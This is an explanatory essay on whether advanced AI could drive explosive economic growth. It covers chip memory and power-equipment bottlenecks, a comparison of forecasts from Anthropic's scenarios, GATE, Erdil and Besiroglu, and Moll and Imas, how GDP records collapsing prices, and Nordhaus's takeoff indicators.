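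Memory is the main shortage inside the computers. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data can move quickly. A Federal Reserve (2026) note describes this memory as a constraint that is becoming binding as models grow. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the type of memory these stacks use.

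Epoch AI estimates that memory now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Spending on memory has therefore risen about 57 percent relative to spending on other components. Scarcity would raise the cost share of an input that is hard to replace, but newer chips also carry more memory, so the rise does not reflect higher prices alone.

New memory plants take years to build. In the meantime, manufacturers can switch production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which leaves less for phones and personal computers. AI companies can also use the memory they have more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million AI agents running at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. The choice of model can affect the number of agents more than a few years'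 growth in memory production.

### Computing capacity has kept growing

Despite these shortages, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip led a surge in supply. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of chips.

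This estimate counts chips when companies sell them, so it would not reveal a growing stock of chips waiting for buildings and power, which some investors worry about. Epoch AI also tracks individual sites using satellite images and permits, which measures more directly what is running. Meta's Prometheus site had no AI computing capacity in operation in September 2025. By late May 2026 it had the equivalent of 760,000 H100 chips, the most at any site Epoch AI had observed. Such projects show what is possible more than what is typical, because their owners are unusually rich.

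The table converts Epoch AI's doubling times into yearly growth and adds the transformer plan.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3-fold |
| Computing capacity of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Power capacity of the largest site | 2.3-fold |
| Siemens Energy's transformer capacity, planned to 2030 | 1.1-fold |

At the largest sites, computing has grown faster than power because each new generation of chips performs more computation per watt. The two growth rates imply that computation per watt has improved by about 43 percent a year. If this holds for all new chips, a 2.5-fold increase in new computing capacity requires only about a 1.75-fold increase in new power capacity. Further gains come from running AI more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year,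 while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The late projects, the six-year turbine backlog and the slow expansion of transformer factories support the view that materials and construction set the pace. The growth of computing capacity, on-site power and the turbine makers' expansion plans support the view that high prices will loosen such constraints within a few years. The evidence for a rapid response is strongest for chips, which engineers can redesign every year or two. For power equipment, high prices have so far increased investment and determined which buyers are served first, but they haven't shortened the wait. Their effect on waiting times should become clearer around 2028 to 2030, when more of the new factories are running.

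Even a 1.75-fold yearly increase in new power capacity is unusually fast for heavy equipment. At that rate, new capacity doubles about every 15 months, close to the pace Binder calculates for a fully automated economy.

### Why a whole economy could behave differently

That similarity is misleading, because people still do nearly all the building. Robots might finish the same data centers much sooner, so today's delays do not show how fast construction could be with full automation.

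The delays are more relevant to an economy in which only cognitive work is cheap. AI companies have the best models and a strong reason to use them on their own projects, yet they still wait for turbines and permits. This suggests that cheap planning can't remove such delays quickly, but the evidence is modest because developers ordered much of the equipment arriving now before the current models existed, and better planning might have more effect on projects that start today.

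The AI industry can also grow by taking resources from other buyers. About 20 percent of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centers, and the rest are utilities and other traditional buyers. Those shares count customers, not gigawatts, but if data centers also take a fifth of the world's turbines, they could triple their supply by outbidding other buyers, without any increase in production. The economy as a whole could not triple this way, because it would need three times as many turbines.

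Even a single industry can grow only briefly by taking a larger share of existing production. If data centers took a fifth of turbine production and their purchases grew 1.75-fold a year, they would need all of today's production in just under three years. After that, their purchases could grow only as fast as manufacturers increased production.

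## Why growth forecasts differ so widely

Forecasts of growth with advanced AI range from a little over 2 percent to about 100 percent a year. Moll and Imas contrast their baseline of 4 to 5 percent for the next 10 to 15 years with much higher figures from AI insiders. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* suggests 30 percent or more within a decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

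Formal models cover nearly as wide a range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that links spending on computing to automation and growth, and *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports its results. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made an earlier case for explosive growth in 2023, when they reviewed the arguments for and against it. The table adds Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast and Binder's calculation for a fully automated economy.

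| Forecast | Yearly growth | When | What machines do | σ | Physical capital and lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti (2026), past patterns continue | 2.3% per person | 2040 | A slowly growing share of all tasks | 0.3 | No separate limits on energy or materials |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | Some tasks, unevenly | None given | Scarce physical inputs hold growth back |
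| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 2030 | 4% of labor tasks, all cognitive | 0.5 | Capital grows when its return rises, with no construction lag |
| The same, substantial | 5.4% | 2030 | 12% | 0.5 | The same |
| The same, extreme | 15.4% | 2030 | 30% | 0.5 | The same |
| *GATE*, default settings | 23% | 2027 | Labor tasks of every kind | 0.6 | Fast expansion costs extra |
| *GATE*, with added frictions | 12% | When AI has automated 40% of tasks | Labor tasks of every kind | 0.6 | Fast expansion costs extra |
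| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% or more | When AI can replace people in most or all work | Most or all tasks | Several cases | Cost of robot hardware uncertain |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Up to 80% | After full automation | Every task | 0, fixed proportions | One month for equipment, six for buildings |

The elasticity σ explains little of this spread. All three Anthropic scenarios use 0.5, yet growth is more than six times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. GATE's value is only slightly higher, and the two models produce similar growth for similar amounts of automation. When AI does 30 percent of tasks, growth is about 15 percent in one model and can exceed 20 percent in the other. This comparison is rough because growth also depends on how fast the share of tasks done by AI is rising.

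### Anthropic's scenarios

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI raises productivity by approximately

labor share × tasks affected × use × gain per task

Labor's share of income is 0.6. The gain is in logarithms, so 0.8 means that AI makes a task about 2.2 times as productive. The scenarios differ in the other three numbers:

- Modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.7 percent
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 3 percent
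- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 14 percent

Each input is about 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but together they make the gain 20 times as large. Cautious economists also disagree because they choose different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached very different conclusions by putting different numbers into the same formula. Acemoglu argues that AI affects at most 5 percent of output, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. If so, even halving the cost of everything AI affects would produce a one-time productivity gain of only about 3.5 percent.

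GDP rises more than productivity because firms also add capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the capital stock is 56 percent higher. Capital in this model is worth 3.5 years of GDP, and nearly all of the increase has to happen in the three and a half years after mid-2026. The extra investment would average about 56 percent of no-AI GDP every year, on top of the roughly 20 percent that Americans normally invest. By comparison, Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for AI data centers averages 3.6 percent.

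By the same calculation, the substantial scenario needs extra investment of about 14 percent of GDP a year, and the modest one needs about 2 percent, which is close to current spending on AI. Cheaper chips could reduce these amounts. Foreign factories could supply some of the equipment, but they would still have to make it.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would. Their reason is that this capital is mostly computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. If capital responds a third as strongly, the extreme scenario adds 21 percent to GDP instead of 32. If investors supply unlimited capital at today's return, it adds 43 percent. The assumption about capital alone can therefore double the result, and even the lowest figure requires a capital stock a third larger.

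The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for them. The scenarios leave out robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

### Growth from digital workers

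Erdil and Besiroglu start from the fact that companies can build AI systems much faster than the human population grows. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, explains that if AI workers are cheap, people spend much of any extra income on making more. The effective workforce could then grow by more than 10 percent a year.

Suppose each worker, human or digital, produces $100,000 a year, and the economy invests a fifth of that in new digital workers that cost $50,000 each. Every 100 workers then fund 40 more in a year. But if each new worker also needs a robot body and factory equipment worth $150,000, the same investment funds only 10. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that growth would exceed 30 percent if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $15,000 a year and people invest at least a fifth of output. They based the cost on computing alone, and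 the extra cost of robot hardware is unclear, according to Epoch AI's summary.

They gave two further reasons to expect explosive growth. More researchers could find more ideas, which would raise everyone's output, and rapid automation could bring a temporary burst of growth even without those ideas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls their review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods.

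### How GATE works

GATE turns the idea of digital workers into a simulation of the world economy. It works in a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and algorithms. Together these determine effective compute, the amount of computing after allowing for better algorithms.
2. Effective compute goes either into training, which lets AI do more kinds of tasks, or into running AI, which adds digital workers for the tasks it can already do.
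3. Human and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital, and part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize people's total consumption, discounted over time. With the model's default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is about 24 percent of world output and about 60 times what the five largest American data center companies spent on capital investment that year. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, $25 trillion would pay for about 600 gigawatts of data centers, more than three times what he expects American developers to finish by 2032.

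Potlogea and Ho call the forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they tested it by adding three frictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose their jobs never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and still becomes explosive at around full automation.

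None of the three frictions is physical. GATE represents the difficulty of building quickly as adjustment costs, which make each unit of new capital more expensive the faster the economy expands. A planner who expects huge gains will pay these costs. But paying more may not shorten a construction lag, as buyers of gas turbines have found. GATE is therefore likely to overstate growth in the early years, even if its later growth rates are possible.

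GATE also lets users add an input that can't grow, such as land or natural resources. For a simple estimate of the effect, suppose machines do all the work, the economy invests a constant share of output, and land initially accounts for 10 percent of costs. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is one, each tenfold increase in capital lowers capital's growth rate by about a fifth, so growth of 30 percent a year would fall to 15 percent after a thousandfold increase. If σ is 0.5, output can never exceed ten times its starting level.

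Other omissions make GATE too cautious, such as the lack of technological progress outside AI. But it also doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, so office work and plumbing follow the same automation schedule. That makes its dates for the physical sectors hard to trust.

### Moll and Imas's argument

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively. Their argument is about how much of that growth will reach GDP. They ask readers how much richer people will be in 15 years before asking about growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people 100 times as rich as they are today.

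This is a useful check, but it relies on intuitions people formed when growth was 2 percent, which AI might change. It also doesn't show how uneven growth could be. If growth stays at 2 percent for five years, it has to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for income to double in 15 years.

They then concede that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Normally growth slows as capital accumulates, because a fixed number of workers have to use more and more machines. If machines do all the work, output rises in proportion to capital, which grows at the rate

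s/v − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, v is the capital needed for a dollar of yearly output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s at 20 percent, v at 3 and δ at 5 percent, roughly the US figures, growth is only 1.7 percent. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth. People would also have to invest much more of their output, as Binder expects them to.

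For double-digit growth to happen in practice, Moll and Imas argue, five assumptions all have to hold. They don't fare equally well.

Moll and Imas's best-supported doubt is whether automation will spread quickly across the whole economy. Robots can still rarely compete with people on cost, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI is now used in about a tenth of the instances of tasks it affects. But their extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth without any robots, so a short burst of fast growth may not require automation across the whole economy.

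Growth forecasts depend partly on how much people will keep spending on what machines make. People may still want things that aren't fully automated, such as care from another person, work in messy surroundings, or goods that need scarce materials. Measured growth is roughly an average of output growth across everything people buy, weighted by spending. If half of spending goes to things whose output is flat, output of the automated half has to grow 20 percent a year for the total to grow 10 percent. If the automated share of spending falls to a tenth, automated output has to double every year to produce the same total growth. This is Baumol's argument, and the history of computers and farming supports it.

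Growth depends on having buyers for the output and firms willing to invest. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total wages in 2030 are almost the same as without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Most of the extra goods would have to go to owners of capital, people who receive government transfers, or firms. A shortage of buyers could cause a recession, but it is less clear why it would last 15 years, since firms in a fast-growing economy would sell much of their output to one another as machines and buildings.

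A single cyberattack that permanently lowered output by 5 percent would reduce average annual growth over 15 years by only about a third of a percentage point. Attacks would have to be frequent, or frighten companies into using AI much less, to lower annual growth from 15 percent to 5 percent.

**Explosive technological progress from automated research.** Korinek and colleagues find that AI raises their measure of technology by only 0.6 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks and ideas take time to accumulate. They consider this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. But explosive growth may not require explosive technological progress, since Binder gets a doubling in about a year with no new technology beyond the automation itself.

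So Moll and Imas overstate their case when they say all five have to hold. The conclusion is still plausible for the next 10 to 15 years, mostly because physical automation is slow and demand continues for what machines can't make.

Moll has also bet against explosive growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he agrees to pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, so it shows only that Moll puts the chance below 20 percent and MacAskill puts it above. Because one fast year is enough, MacAskill could win through a one-time gain even if weak links slowed growth again soon afterward.

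### What GDP records when a price collapses

GDP weights goods by how much people spend on them. When a product's price collapses, its weight usually shrinks, so further improvements to it add little to measured GDP growth.

Suppose an economy spends $30 on cognitive output, such as advice and software, and $70 on physical goods. If the price of cognitive output falls 100-fold, physical output stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.5, people buy ten times as much cognitive output but spend a tenth as much on it. The table assumes that prices fall gradually and statisticians keep updating the weights.

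| | Price of cognitive output | Quantity of cognitive output | Its share of spending | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 30% | 100 |
| After a 100-fold price fall | 0.01 | 10 | 4% | 137 |
| After another 100-fold fall | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.4% | 142 |

Cognitive output has grown 100-fold and GDP 42 percent. Using the original prices, statisticians would have reported that GDP grew 31-fold. The 42 percent figure is the better guide to how much people have gained, because by the end they have so much advice and software that more of it is worth little without more physical goods. A low growth rate would then reflect a real limit that better statistics would not remove.

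*On not feeling the AGI* notes that agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, even though corn yields rose enormously.

AI's weight is still growing, however. The newsletter *Import AI 459* reports that American spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Prices have been falling, but buyers have increased their purchases even faster. We would expect this if σ were above one for now, though much of the spending is investment in the hope of future sales.

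The statistics also have real gaps. GDP largely leaves out what people do for themselves at home with AI, such as planning a trip or diagnosing a broken boiler. If statisticians miss an improvement in quality, they undercount output. According to a study described in the newsletter, this could matter more for AI than for earlier technologies, because AI may replace human labor on a large scale instead of complementing it.

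Investment in AI infrastructure can also add little to US GDP when the equipment is made abroad. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data center build-out has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment and its value counts toward the GDP of the countries that made it. He also sees signs that AI has raised productivity, but considers them small and debatable.

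### Which disagreements are about economics

Coey attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to economists taking weak links much more seriously, but this explains only part of it. Jones helped write both the forecast of 2.3 percent growth in 2040 and the scenario of 15.4 percent in 2030, and both include weak links. Their results differ mainly because AI takes over tasks at very different speeds in the two.

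Growth forecasts would differ even if everyone agreed about the technology, because some of the disagreements are about economics. Suppose everyone expected robots to do all physical work at a competitive cost from 2035. Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast would no longer apply, since growth in their model also explodes once machines do everything. But Moll and Imas would still have reasons to expect less growth than Binder does, because they would disagree with him about how much people will spend on human services, how much they will invest, and whether firms can find buyers. Past data help to estimate spending on human services, but nobody has observed how much people save in an economy that can double in a year or two.

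If everyone expected robots to stay too expensive for most jobs until 2050, Binder's growth rates would be irrelevant until then, and Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers could do only cognitive work. Forecasters would still disagree about how large the one-time gain from cheap cognitive work is and how fast it arrives. A 43 percent gain would add about 13 percentage points to annual growth if spread over three years, and 2.4 points if spread over fifteen. The size and speed of the gain depend heavily on σ, the supply of capital, and how quickly companies adopt AI.

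The largest disagreement, between growth of a few percent and an economy that doubles every year or two, is therefore mostly about when machines will do physical work cheaply. Economics matters more for how much of the resulting expansion appears in GDP. More discussion may not resolve the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that technologists and economists still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

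### Nordhaus's indicators and their latest readings

In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which progress in computing makes growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs to look for:

- Capital can easily replace labor, which means that σ between them is above one.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- Capital is growing faster than output.
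- The share going to computers, software and other information capital is rising.
- More productivity growth is escaping the official statistics.

He concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a tracker that keeps the signs for productivity, capital's share and information capital, and adds others such as interest rates and energy use. It drops substitution and unrecorded growth because they are hard to measure regularly. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which could move either way. The ratio may rise at first if companies build a lot of capital that adds little output, but it should fall if machines later need no workers and each dollar of capital produces more.

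For each indicator, the tracker estimates a range of normal values from data up to 2019. A reading in the top 20 percent of that range counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one in the top 5 percent as strong evidence. These were the readings in mid-2026:

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Computing and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
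| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share across the supply chain |

Stanford's researchers see "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Five of the tracker's 12 indicators scored mild or strong, while two or three would do so by chance if nothing unusual were happening. But the tracker centers its ranges on 2010 levels, so trends already under way before 2019 also count as evidence. Both strong readings continue such trends, and many of the indicators tend to move together.

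Capital's share across the supply chain would approach 100 percent if machines built more machines without people, but it shows no sign of rising. In electronics, the industry that has gained most from the AI boom, the share is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is lower now than at its peak earlier this century.
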